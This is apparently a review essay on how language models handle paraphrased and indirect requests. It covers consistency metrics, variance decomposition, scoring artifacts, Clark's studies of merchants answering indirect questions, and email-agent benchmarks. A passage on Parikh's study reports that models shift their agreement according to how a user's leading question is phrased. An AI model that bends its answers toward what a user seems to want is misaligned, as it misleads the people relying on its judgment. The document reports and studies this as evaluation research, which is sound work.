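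XParaCon = −log₂[(1/n) Σᵢ SD(accᵢ₁, accᵢ₂, accᵢ₃)].

A higher score means more consistency, and each extra point means half the average standard deviation. On general-knowledge questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.43, which corresponds to an average standard deviation of about 0.09. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.19, or about 0.22. The comparison is biased against Llama because Choi used that model to select the questions.

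XParaCon measures how consistent a model is, not how accurate, and a higher score means greater consistency. On mathematics questions, Mistral-7B scored 2.73 with 34% of its answers correct, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.92 with 74% correct.

Some measures don't need a correct answer, which makes them useful for opinion questions and open-ended requests, where researchers may not have agreed on one. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) rewords a prompt k times, takes one answer to each wording, and reports the share that match the most common answer. The answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, agreed only 23.8% of the time.

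### Errors from the wording and errors from the problem

A child who gets a word problem about 7 + 7 wrong may have misunderstood the story or may be unable to add. *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) presents a way to separate these two kinds of error in language models.

They start with θ, the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right. If θ is 1 or 0, the wording made no difference to that problem. If θ is 0.5, the model's success depends entirely on which wording it happens to receive. Their measure of consistency, P_C, is the probability that the model is right on both or wrong on both of two wordings of the same problem:

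P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)],

where E means the average over all problems. They then split the total variance in correctness into two parts:

total variance = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ).

The first part of the variance comes from differences between wordings of the same problem, and the second from differences between problems. For example, two models could both be 80% accurate. If one gets every wording right on 80% of problems and every wording wrong on the rest, its P_C is 1, and all of its variance comes from differences between problems. If the other gets 80% of the wordings right on every problem, its P_C is 1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.68, and all of its variance comes from differences between wordings.

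To estimate these quantities, Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems. In one problem, a woman throws a bowling ball, and the model must decide whether "The bowling ball falls in the gutter first" makes it more or less likely that she gets a strike. The most accurate model had a P_C of about 0.9. That figure is mainly of historical interest because the models are now several generations old, but the method can be applied to any model. Srikanth and colleagues also found that on three of their four sets of problems, a model was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on the more varied human ones. Evaluations that rely on machine-written paraphrases may therefore make models look more consistent than they are.

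The formula for P_C overestimates agreement when there are only a few wordings. In the worked example, θ is 0.5 on 18 tasks and 0 or 1 on the others, so E[θ(1 − θ)] is 0.045 and the formula gives 0.91, but the two wordings agree on only 82% of tasks. This happens because the formula is equivalent to drawing two wordings at random and sometimes drawing the same one twice. Multiplying E[θ(1 − θ)] by k/(k − 1), where k is the number of wordings, corrects for these repeats. With two wordings, this doubles 0.045 to 0.09, and the formula gives the correct 0.82. With about eight wordings per problem, as in the study, the correction is small.

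The correction greatly changes how the variance is split in the worked example. Overall accuracy is 85%, so the total variance is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Differences within tasks account for 0.09, or 71% of the total. Without the correction, they would seem to account for only 35%.

Even the corrected 71% is not all due to wording. Most of the models that Srikanth and colleagues tested were classifiers that give the same answer every time they receive the same text. Chat assistants' answers to the same text often vary, and if an evaluator runs each wording only once, this method counts that random variation as an effect of wording.

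### Running the same wording again

Chance alone would produce the worked example's flip rate of 18% if the assistant succeeded 90% of the time with either wording. McNemar's test gives some reason to think the wording mattered, because far more flips went in one direction than the other, but it doesn't show how many flips the wording caused.

To estimate that, the evaluator has to run the same wording more than once. Suppose that on a particular task the model succeeds with probability p in the direct wording and q in the indirect one. One attempt with each wording gives different outcomes with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two attempts with the direct wording give different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), and two attempts with the indirect wording with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the two repeat-run figures from the first leaves

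p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

If the wording has no effect, p and q are equal and the remainder is zero. Otherwise, outcomes differ more often between wordings than between repeats of one wording. Suppose repeating the direct wording changed the outcome on 10 of the 100 tasks and repeating the indirect wording changed it on 14. The average is 12, so random variation would account for 12 of the 18 percentage points in the flip rate, and the wording for about six. These figures are estimates too, and with only 100 tasks an excess of one or two points could easily be noise.

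The best-to-worst spread is especially vulnerable to noise because it uses only the most extreme results. If a model has an 85% chance of success on each of 100 tasks in any wording, its best and worst scores will differ by chance alone by about 4 points on average with two wordings, and by about 12 points with twelve. Researchers therefore can't compare spreads fairly if one evaluation used many more wordings than another.

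Many evaluators try to avoid random variation by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely next fragment of text at each step. However, *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that commercial models still give different responses to identical prompts at this setting, partly because of rounding in their arithmetic.

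A temperature of zero also hides how close a decision was. Suppose a model chooses between acting on a request and ignoring it, and a change of wording lowers the probability that it acts from 51% to 49%. At temperature zero, its response changes. If the probability instead falls from 95% to 55%, the response stays the same, even though the wording had a much larger effect. Repeated runs at a normal temperature would show the size of both changes.

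*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures random variation with 10 repeats of one wording, and variation due to wording with 30 different wordings at temperature zero. A model that always refuses to answer could appear perfectly stable because its response never varies, so the study leaves random variation undefined in such cases instead of recording it as zero.

In studies that measure how much responses vary when the same prompt is repeated, rewording the prompt has often produced much more variation. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that use images of a robot to score its progress on an instruction. The study repeated 300 cases ten times each. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when the instruction stayed the same and 0.52 when it was paraphrased.

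Jack and colleagues found a smaller but still clear difference in product recommendations. They asked GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with web search, questions such as "best CRM" (software for managing customer relationships). They measured the overlap between two lists of recommendations by dividing the number of products on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 0.50 to 0.61 when they repeated a prompt, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did, and fell to 0.29 when they made what they called cosmetic changes to the wording. Letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference.

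The second result is weaker evidence that models misunderstand rewordings. The repeat runs and the rewordings used different sets of questions. A small change in wording can also make a search tool find different web pages, which would affect the recommendations even if the model understood both questions the same way. Some of the cosmetic changes were also not strict paraphrases, because "What are the best CRMs?" calls for several products, while one is enough to answer "recommend a CRM."

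Evaluators of indirect requests need another baseline, because any rewording might change some responses, whether or not it makes the request less direct. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that researchers should compare the change they care about with a harmless one, such as a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text. An evaluator could first measure how often the outcome flips between two direct wordings, such as "Summarise this email" and "Give me a summary of this email". If the outcome flips just as often between "Summarise this email" and "Can you summarise this email?", the model may be sensitive to wording in general rather than to indirectness in particular.

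### Whether scoring creates the inconsistency

Repeated runs don't correct for faulty scoring, because a scorer can make the same mistake every time. Much of the early evidence that models are sensitive to wording relied on automatic scorers that accepted only a narrow range of answers.

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), the largest of these early studies, tested 20 models on 39 tasks with thousands of reworded instructions. Changing the wording often changed which model did best. On a task about homophones, GPT-3.5 Turbo came first of four OpenAI models with one wording and last with another. But on the tasks from the BIG-bench collection, the scorer accepted only an exact match with the expected text, so it would have marked a correct answer wrong if it was in a different form.

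Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Flaw or Artifact?* how much sensitivity would remain with better scoring. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and the format of the answer options. They scored most of the answers twice, first with conventional automatic methods and then with another language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

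With conventional scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, on the ARC-Challenge science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was only 0.005. Rankings of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results without a language model as judge.

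Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording may be more a flaw in evaluation than in the models. Their evidence is strong for overall accuracy but weaker for individual questions. They had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answer was either always right or always wrong, while on the other 27%, whether it was right depended on the template.

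The results for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge show how both findings can be true. Its overall accuracy barely changed, but its correctness changed on 14% of the questions that people checked. These changes must have mostly cancelled out, like the reverse flips in the worked example. A question counts toward the 14% if just one of its 12 results differs from the rest, and the researchers didn't repeat each template, so some of the changes could be noise. Still, the low standard deviation doesn't show that a user would get the same answer from every wording.

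Other researchers have looked at why scorers reject answers. In an example from Alkaeed, a model had to diagnose a patient and return the result in JSON, a structured data format. With one rewording of the request, it still gave the correct diagnosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but labelled the fields incorrectly. With another, it changed the diagnosis to pulmonary edema. A strict scorer would fail both responses, although only the second is medically wrong.

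Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured content and format separately. They asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news articles into four categories and return the category in JSON, along with supporting quotations. They wrote four versions of the instructions with identical requirements and ran each version three times.

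For most of the models, rewording the instructions had little effect on the category they chose but could break the output format. Qwen2.5-7B produced usable JSON 99% of the time with the original instructions and 31% with one rewording, although it chose the same category for 94% of articles. In one case it correctly chose "Sports" but left the brackets off a list, which made the JSON invalid.

Their repeat runs show that wording had a small effect on the categories too. When they ran the original instructions three times, Qwen2.5-7B chose the same category every time for 97.7% of articles. Random variation could therefore explain a difference between two runs on at most 2.3% of articles, but the model's categories differed between the original and reworded instructions on about 5% to 6%. Olmo-3-7B's categories matched on only 20% to 35% of articles when the wording changed, but they also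 matched across all three runs of the original instructions on only 34%, so much of its apparent sensitivity to wording may have been general unreliability.

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, found that format problems can be even more common. They tested five small models on 150 queries, each with five rewordings. When the original prompt asked for a bare label or a single choice, the models often responded to the rewordings in conversational prose. Only about 22% of those responses contained the correct label as a whole word, though this check would miss correct answers phrased differently. Prose is also a mistake only if the reworded prompt still asks for a bare label.

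A model can understand a request and still fail to complete the task. It might offer to summarise an email instead of summarising it, or return invalid JSON when another program has to read the output. Evaluators can measure both understanding and task completion by scoring content and format separately.

Multiple-choice tests have a related problem when researchers score them by the probability that a model assigns to the text of each option. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained English and Spanish models on translations of the same documents, which should have given them the same knowledge. The English models still scored several points higher on standard tests, but the smallest pair did equally well when they wrote their own answers to one set of questions.

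The researchers then replaced each correct option with whichever of several paraphrases the model found most probable. Accuracy rose by about 8 points in the smallest English model and 14 points in the larger ones. These gains exaggerate the problem, because choosing the most probable wording for only the correct option can't lower its score. The method they propose, ParaEval, is fairer because it uses the most probable paraphrase of every option. It reduced the gap between the English and Spanish models to less than one point, which suggests that much of the original gap came from how familiar the models were with the wording of the options.

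### Shifts that remain when the format is fixed

If scoring explained all of the inconsistency, it should disappear when models can give only a few simple answers. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested this on five models with 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases. The models were told to answer with exactly "Yes", "No" or "Neither", and the temperature was set to zero.

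The models were fairly consistent. Each question's score was the share of its answers that matched the most common one, and the three most consistent models averaged about 90%. That average doesn't show how many questions were affected by wording. With five paraphrases, a single odd answer lowers a question's score to 80%, so an average of 90% could mean that half the questions had one odd answer. It could also mean that only a sixth of the questions were affected, if their answers were split as evenly as possible among the three choices.

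The models differed more clearly in kappa, which was 0.64 to 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Reasoner, but only about 0.31 for Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model that answers "Yes" to almost everything will give matching answers most of the time even if its answers depend little on the question, and kappa corrects for this.

Scoring errors don't explain these shifts, because the answers are too short for the scorer to misread. But the researchers didn't rule out other explanations. They ran each prompt only once, and some of the paraphrases are arguably different questions. One is whether governments should eliminate university tuition fees, and another is whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone could say yes to the second and no to the first, since generous loans or grants might remove the burden without abolishing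 fees.

Some sensitivity also remains in larger tests. *Brittlebench* (2026) alters questions from widely used benchmarks without changing their meaning. Performance fell by up to about 21%, and the alterations accounted for up to half of the variance in performance. These are the largest effects, not typical ones, and they reflect other kinds of changes as well as rewording. Janeiro and colleagues cite a lower maximum of 12% for the most capable models.

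Requiring a fixed format can change what a model answers. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary chat responses with responses in JSON. When the prompt was to pick a word, "serendipity" made up 41% of the answers in ordinary chat and 64% in JSON. A required format could therefore narrow the range of answers and make a model seem more consistent than it is in conversation.

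*The Format Tax* (2026) found that requiring a particular format also lowers the accuracy of many open models, though it has little effect on most recent closed ones. Most of the loss comes from the instruction to use the format, and separating the task from the formatting recovers much of the lost accuracy. For indirect requests, an evaluator could let the model respond naturally and extract the result afterwards. This would also avoid adding a formal instruction to a casual hint, since the instruction might alert the model that the user wants something.

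A person or a model still has to judge the natural response. Hua and colleagues found that their language-model judge agreed closely with people, and that a different judge gave similar results. But judges' decisions also depend on how their instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares 50 versions of these instructions and finds no style of wording that reliably makes different models agree more. Evaluators can't rely on careful phrasing alone, so they have to compare the judge's decisions with human ones on a sample of responses to each wording of the request. If the judge is stricter than people about responses to hints, the results will show a difference between direct and indirect requests that didn't come from the model being tested.

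## Whether the wordings really ask for the same thing

A model may summarise an email when the user writes "Summarise this email" but not when the user writes "This email goes on forever". Even if the evaluator scores fairly and finds the same difference on repeated runs, someone could defend the model by arguing that the user asked for two different things. Whether that argument succeeds depends on what two wordings must have in common to count as the same request.

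### Three grades of sameness

Two wordings can match in three respects:

- **Same answer:** the replies that would satisfy one speaker would also satisfy the other.
- **Same action:** the things a hearer could do to satisfy one speaker would also satisfy the other.
- **Same commitments:** both wordings put the speaker equally on record as having asked, and leave the hearer equally free to do nothing.

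Here is how the window sentences compare with "Open the window."

| Wording and situation | Same answer | Same action | Same commitments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Can you open the window?" | Yes | Yes | Nearly, though the question offers the hearer an excuse |
| "The air feels stuffy", when the window is the only remedy | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The air feels stuffy", when the room also has a fan | Yes: "Sure, I'll sort it out" suits both | No | No |

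In the middle row, Bob satisfies Ann by opening the window whichever sentence she uses. But if she says "Open the window", he has to open it or refuse. If she says "The air feels stuffy", he can agree and leave the window shut, and she can say she was only talking about the air.

The strict test for paraphrases leaves out commitments, but they still matter when the hearer is unsure, because they determine how bad it is to do nothing. In Clark's example, someone asks "What did you think of *Vanity Fair*?" to hint that the hearer should return the book to the library. The hearer can promise to return it today, or can just talk about the novel. Clark suggests that the speaker may intend to leave both options open, and so mean the request only half seriously. If so, a hearer who just talks about the novel hasn't misunderstood her.

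### What 950 merchants did

Clark tested how people respond to different wordings by having a 23-year-old woman telephone 950 merchants around San Francisco, including shopkeepers, bank clerks and restaurant owners. She made one request per call and wrote down the reply word for word. In the first of five experiments, she asked 150 shops for their closing time, using each of five wordings with 30 shops.

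| Wording | Literal answer only | Literal answer and closing time | Closing time only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "What time do you close tonight?" | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?" | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| "Would you mind telling me what time you close tonight?" | 0% | 23% | 70% |
| "Do you close before seven tonight?" | 13% | 57% | 27% |
| "I was wondering whether you close before seven tonight." | 3% | 60% | 37% |

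A literal answer here is a "yes" or "no". The few remaining replies were uncooperative or fitted none of the categories.

Clark modelled the merchants as guessing what the caller meant. Let q be the probability that a merchant answers the literal question, and r the probability that a merchant who has answered it goes on to give the information. Merchants who skip the literal question always give the information. The three kinds of reply then have these probabilities:

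- literal answer only: q(1 − r)
- both: qr
- information only: 1 − q

Clark interpreted q as the merchants' estimate of how likely the caller was to want an answer to the literal question, and r as their estimate of how likely she was to want the closing time. For "Do you close before seven tonight?", q is (13 + 57)/97 = 0.72 and r is 57/70 = 0.81. For "Could you tell me...?", q is zero.

These wordings differ in several ways at once, so Clark ran a cleaner comparison with bank clerks. The caller asked 50 of them "Can you tell me what the interest is on your regular savings account?" and another 50 "Are you able to tell me...?" Both wordings ask about the same ability, but the second is a less familiar way to make a request. The share of clerks who answered the literal question rose from 16% with the first wording to 34% with the second. But 100% of clerks gave the interest rate when asked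 "Can you...?" and 94% did when asked "Are you able...?", so the less familiar form mostly added a courteous "yes". If an assistant gave the rate in response to the first wording but only said "yes" to the second, a difference in meaning would be a weak justification, because only two of the 50 clerks asked the second way did that.

People split much more when the literal question was worth asking for its own sake. When the caller asked 100 liquor merchants whether a bottle of Jim Beam cost more than $5 or $6, 22% said only "yes" or "no", while 77% told her the price. In another experiment she began with either "I want to buy some bourbon" or "I've got $5 to spend", then asked whether the bottle cost more than $5. Mentioning her budget raised q from 0.50 to 0.67, presumably because a $5 limit was an obvious reason to want a yes or no.

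Small changes inside a sentence could matter even more than its form. When asked "Do you accept Master Charge cards?", 94% of the restaurants that accepted them answered with a bare "yes", although all of them took other cards too. With "Do you accept credit cards?", 44% gave a bare "yes" and 54% listed their cards. With "Do you accept any kinds of credit cards?", only 10% gave a bare "yes". Clark argues that restaurant owners worked out the caller's plan. Someone who names one card probably wants to pay with it, so "yes" is enough, but someone who asks about kinds of card probably needs to hear which ones the restaurant takes.

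So the different-meanings explanation works for only some indirect wordings. It fits "Do you accept credit cards?", where people themselves divided almost evenly, but it does little to explain why a model mishandles "Are you able to tell me...?" The experiments don't show how often one person would respond differently to different wordings, because each merchant heard only one. They also covered only information that took the merchant almost no effort to give. None of the calls used a pure hint, such as "Stores seem to close early now", which Clark mentions as an even less direct way of asking for the closing time. Merchants would probably have disagreed more about what the caller wanted if she had used one.

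### Why people ask indirectly, and whether the reasons apply to a machine

Politeness is the usual explanation for indirect requests. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) summarises Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's 1987 theory, which distinguishes two kinds of politeness. Positive politeness affirms the listener through compliments and interest, while negative politeness makes an imposition smaller through hedging and indirectness. "Can you loan me $100?" is negative politeness, since it makes declining easier. In experiments reported in *Polite responses to polite requests* (Clark and Schunk, 1980), people judged a request more polite the more its literal meaning implied a benefit for the listener, within reason. They also judged a reply more polite the more it attended to everything the speaker meant.

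Politeness on its own needn't change what someone is asking for. Clark describes an unpublished experiment in which 100 bank clerks heard an indirect request for the closing time. For half of them, it began with "I'm very sorry to bother you but". Those clerks were no more likely than the others to answer the literal question.

Deniability is a different motive, which Steven Pinker, Martin Nowak and James Lee (2008) analysed with the example of a driver who considers bribing a police officer to avoid a ticket. An open offer works on a corrupt officer but gets the driver arrested by an honest one. A veiled offer also works on the corrupt officer, who recognises it, while the honest officer can't prove anything and just writes the ticket. The driver gains from being vague because he doesn't know which kind of officer he has met. Deniability therefore depends on the third grade of sameness,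 because the veiled offer seeks the same action as the open one without the same commitment.

Someone who asks an assistant to summarise an email has little of this motive. They risk no awkwardness or punishment by asking openly, and have no friendship with the assistant to protect. They might want deniability if other people will read the conversation, but for everyday tasks an evaluator has little reason to assume that a hint is meant to be deniable.

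Some people make polite, indirect requests to chat assistants, but others don't. In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026) analysed 30 conversations in which people followed a recipe with help from a chat assistant that a human secretly operated. Sixteen users were what the researchers call hyper-efficient and moved through the recipe with messages such as "next". Eight others were markedly more polite and sometimes hinted at what they wanted, with messages such as "I'm ready for the next step". The study also cites earlier work in which people softened requests to humans but not to machines. With only 30 users, the proportions are rough, but both styles occur. A user who types "I'm ready for the next step" halfway through a recipe plainly wants the next step.

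People may hint not only out of concern for the hearer's feelings but also because they don't know what to ask for, as when a user writes "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing." The second reason applies to a machine at least as much as to a person. Such a hint differs from any particular direct request, because a request like "Free up some disk space" names one remedy, while the user wants whichever remedy works.

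### When a rewording adds a social cue

Some rewordings keep the question but signal which answer the user hopes for. "Is this the better choice?" and "This is the better choice, right?" ask about the same fact, but the second also expresses the speaker's opinion. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency in Large Language Models*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) tested additions of this kind on yes/no questions, as well as synonym and antonym replacements. Many models became more likely to answer "Yes" when the wording sought agreement. Some of these tendencies existed before developers trained the models to follow instructions, and that training didn't fully remove them.

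Models can also favour "yes" or "no" regardless of what the answer means. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards "no" in English, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. The two findings are compatible, because a model could lean towards "no" overall and still say "yes" more often when the user seeks agreement. An evaluator who uses yes/no questions has to ask each one both ways, so that "yes" agrees with each side once. Otherwise, a preference for one word will look like a reaction to the wording.

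Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions between two reasonable options, such as what to name a cat. On average, models agreed with 48% of neutral questions such as "Is Luna the better choice?", 41% of statements ending in "right?" and 68% of those ending in "maybe?" In five of six model families, adding "right?" slightly increased agreement in the oldest models but reduced it in the newest. The effect went from +4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most of the early increases were too small to be sure of, but the drop in recent models is clear.

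The newer models don't appear to be sensibly resisting a leading question, because they don't resist when the user reveals the same preference in another way. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Both wordings show that the user prefers Luna, so a difference in what the user wants doesn't explain why one lowers agreement and the other raises it. Parikh concludes that the models respond to the construction itself.

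The higher agreement with "maybe?" is easier to defend. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" could mean "Might Luna be better?", and a model can reasonably answer yes for both names. Parikh reduced this ambiguity by comparing "I should go with Luna, right?" with "I should go with Luna, maybe?" The gap shrank from 27 points to 21, so a difference in meaning might explain some of the original gap but probably not most of it.

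The measured effect of "right?" also depended on the neutral question it was compared with. Models approved 71% of the time when asked "Should I go with Luna?", and "right?" lowered agreement by 17 points compared with that question. When the neutral question named both cats, models approved only 31% of the time, and "right?" lowered agreement by about one point. A study of indirect requests could mislead in the same way if it uses a single direct wording as its baseline.

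### How far people agree about what a remark asks for

An evaluator who calls a response to a hint wrong needs some idea of how people would interpret the hint. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote 30 prompts that imply something without stating it, and asked 51 people to sort them by whether the user wanted information, guidance on what to do, or a response to their feelings. The prompts are not rewordings of one request, so the results concern how clear such remarks are, not how consistently models respond to different wordings.

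Two people picked the same category 61% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for many raters, was 0.41, which is usually considered moderate agreement. Everyone agreed on the clearest prompt, but on the least clear one the most popular category got only 43% of the votes. The researchers wrote the prompts to fit the categories, so remarks from real users might well divide people more.

GPT-4o chose the most popular category for 26 of the 30 prompts, and GPT-3.5 for 10. The different-meanings explanation also predicts that models will be unsure about the same prompts as people are. GPT-4's scores for the three categories followed the spread of human votes, with R² (the share of variation in one set of numbers that another accounts for) between 0.71 and 0.97. GPT-3.5's R² was at most 0.11. Both models are old, but the contrast shows that this prediction can fail, so the explanation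 doesn't automatically excuse every model.

Hota and Jokinen then gave models a short description of the kind of intention behind each prompt. Eighty-four people rated the responses as more relevant and better than responses written without it, mostly by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale. In a follow-up, 29 people compared ten pairs of responses and chose the one written with the description 67.6% of the time. The researchers had picked those pairs from cases where earlier ratings differed by more than two points, so the figure doesn't estimate how often users would prefer such responses in general. The ratings show that people value responses that address the intention, but they don't measure whether models can identify it unaided, because the models were told what it was.

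### Whether to act, answer or ask

Sometimes the literal answer is the right one. A user who asks an assistant "Can you read handwriting?" may well want to know whether it can, since users often don't know what an assistant can do. Clark found weak evidence that people take a literal question more seriously when its answer is less obvious. When a caller asked liquor merchants whether they could tell her a price, q was 0.16, and when she asked whether they could tell her the closing time, q was 0.08. An assistant's abilities are less obvious than a shopkeeper's, so even a conventional form can be more ambiguous when the listener is an assistant.

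When a response takes little effort, the hearer can often address both the literal meaning and the possible request. Most of the merchants who heard "Do you close before seven tonight?" answered the question and also gave the closing time. Similarly, an assistant could agree that an email is long and add a two-sentence summary. Hobbs and Robinson (1979) observed in *Why Ask?* that a reply can be appropriate because it serves the questioner's higher goals, even if it doesn't answer the question directly. For example, 38% of the restaurant owners in Clark's study who took no credit cards told the caller that she could pay by cheque.

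Two large developers also tell their models to look past the literal words of a request. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to the goals behind them. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec warns against deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, which bears on "Can you...?" questions. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another update, on October 29, with clearer guidance on human intent.

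"Where appropriate" leaves open when a question is worth asking, but the earlier rule for acting on a hint extends to this case. As before, p is the probability that the user wants the action, b is the benefit of a wanted action and c is the harm of an unwanted one. Let k be the cost of asking, such as the delay and annoyance, and assume the user answers truthfully. The three options are then worth, on average:

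- act: pb − (1 − p)c
- ask, then act if the user says yes: pb − k
- do nothing, or just answer literally: 0

Asking beats doing nothing when pb > k, and beats acting when (1 − p)c > k. So asking is best when

k/b < p < 1 − k/c.

In the two earlier cases, a hint made p equal to 0.7. If b is 1, k is 0.4 and, for the window, c is also 1, asking is best only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Bob's p is above that range, so he should just open the window. For "My inbox is a mess", with the same b and k but c equal to 9, asking is best when p is between 0.4 and about 0.96, so the assistant should ask. The more harm a mistake would do, the wider the range in which asking is best.

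None of this applies to requests that an assistant ought to decline, since it should decline them however the user words them.

Asking a question also causes a longer delay when the user is away. In a chat, the user can reply within seconds, but an agent that stops to ask at midnight may get nothing done until morning. It therefore has more reason to go ahead with steps it can undo and ask only before those it can't.

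## Whether assistants complete the same work when asked indirectly

A paired design can also show whether an assistant finishes the same work when the user asks indirectly. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) applied this design to email assistants.

### Three email benchmarks with fixed outcomes

Chen's team used three existing benchmarks. In EnronQA, a search tool retrieves five emails from one person's inbox, and the model uses them to answer a question. The team sampled 400 questions, and another language model compared each answer with a known correct one. The other two benchmarks, ToolTalk and WorkBench, test agents. ToolTalk has 50 conversations containing 194 user messages, and an agent succeeds on a conversation only if it makes every required tool call and takes no incorrect action. WorkBench has 90 email tasks in a simulated office, and an agent succeeds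 on a task only if it leaves the office's records in exactly the right state.

A language model rewrote each request in ten styles, keeping its facts, names and correct outcome the same. Automatic checks removed versions that changed the task. Six of the styles were indirect, formal, casual, verbose, emotional and ungrammatical. The other four, direct, concise, calm and grammatical, were plain rewrites used as controls to measure the effect of rewording alone.

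The main model was OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra. The first row below shows its scores with the original requests, and the other rows show the change in percentage points for seven of the styles. Asterisks mark changes statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Wording | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original (score) | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Direct | +0.3 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
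| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Verbose | −3.0* | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Concise | 0.0 | −9.0* | +4.1 |
| Emotional | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5* |

Of the ten styles, only indirect wording significantly lowered the score on all three benchmarks. A simulated version of Singapore English did so too, with smaller losses. The study made 42 comparisons for the main model, so about two would look significant by chance, but the p-values for indirect wording were all below 0.01. Direct rewrites made little difference, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the losses. On ToolTalk, the agent completed 51% of conversations with direct rewrites and 30% with indirect ones.

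The loss on ToolTalk looks so large partly because a single missed call fails the whole conversation, and a conversation has about four user messages. If the messages were independent and equally hard, completing 52% of conversations would mean handling 85% of messages correctly, and completing 30% would mean handling 74%. On that rough calculation, a loss of 11 points per message becomes a loss of 22 points per conversation. On WorkBench, the share of failed tasks roughly doubled, from 9% to 20%.

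The net loss on EnronQA is 13 questions out of 400. The reported McNemar's test p-value of 0.007 fits a split of 17 questions lost and four gained, so about 5% of answers flipped between right and wrong. The same calculation gives 20 flips for verbose wording, 12 for formal wording and four for the calm rewrites. The model answered each version once, so some flips could be due to chance, but the low count for the calm rewrites suggests that only a few were.

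### Work left undone

Indirect wording only occasionally made the right email harder for an email assistant to find. With the study's best search tool, the right email was among the five results for 93.5% of the original questions. Indirect wording lowered that figure by 1.8 points and accuracy by 3.2 points, so the assistant lost some accuracy even when the search had found the right email.

Verbose wording caused search failures. With an older search tool that matches words, padding the request lowered the share of questions for which the tool found the right email by 28 points, and accuracy fell by 26 points. With a better tool, accuracy fell by only 3 points. The better tool didn't help with indirect wording, which lowered the main model's accuracy by 2.3 points with the older tool and 3.2 points with the better one.

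Chen and colleagues also classified the main model's wrong answers on EnronQA when it had the right email. Across all ten styles, 44 answers were marked wrong on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original wording. In six of these cases the model misread the question, for instance by giving a name when the user wanted a time. Nine were marked wrong only because the reference answer was defective or the judge was too strict. These counts don't separate indirect wording from the other styles. The six marked styles, which include indirect wording, turned about 4% of correct answers into wrong ones when a question asked for two or more things, compared with 1.6% for simple questions.

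On ToolTalk, indirect wording mainly led agents to leave out required actions. The main model's recall, the share of required calls it made, fell by 11.3 points. Its rate of incorrect actions rose by 3.0 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The other two models showed the same pattern. Formal wording lowered the main model's recall by 10.3 points, also without a significant rise in incorrect actions.

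WorkBench shows more clearly how indirect and formal wording differ. The agent attempted each of the 90 tasks three times. Assuming every attempt without a tool call failed, the published rates imply the following breakdown.

| Outcome on WorkBench | Original | Indirect | Formal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the task | 90.7% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Made an unwanted change | 8.9% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
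| Never called a tool | 0.4% | 1.5% | 12.2% |
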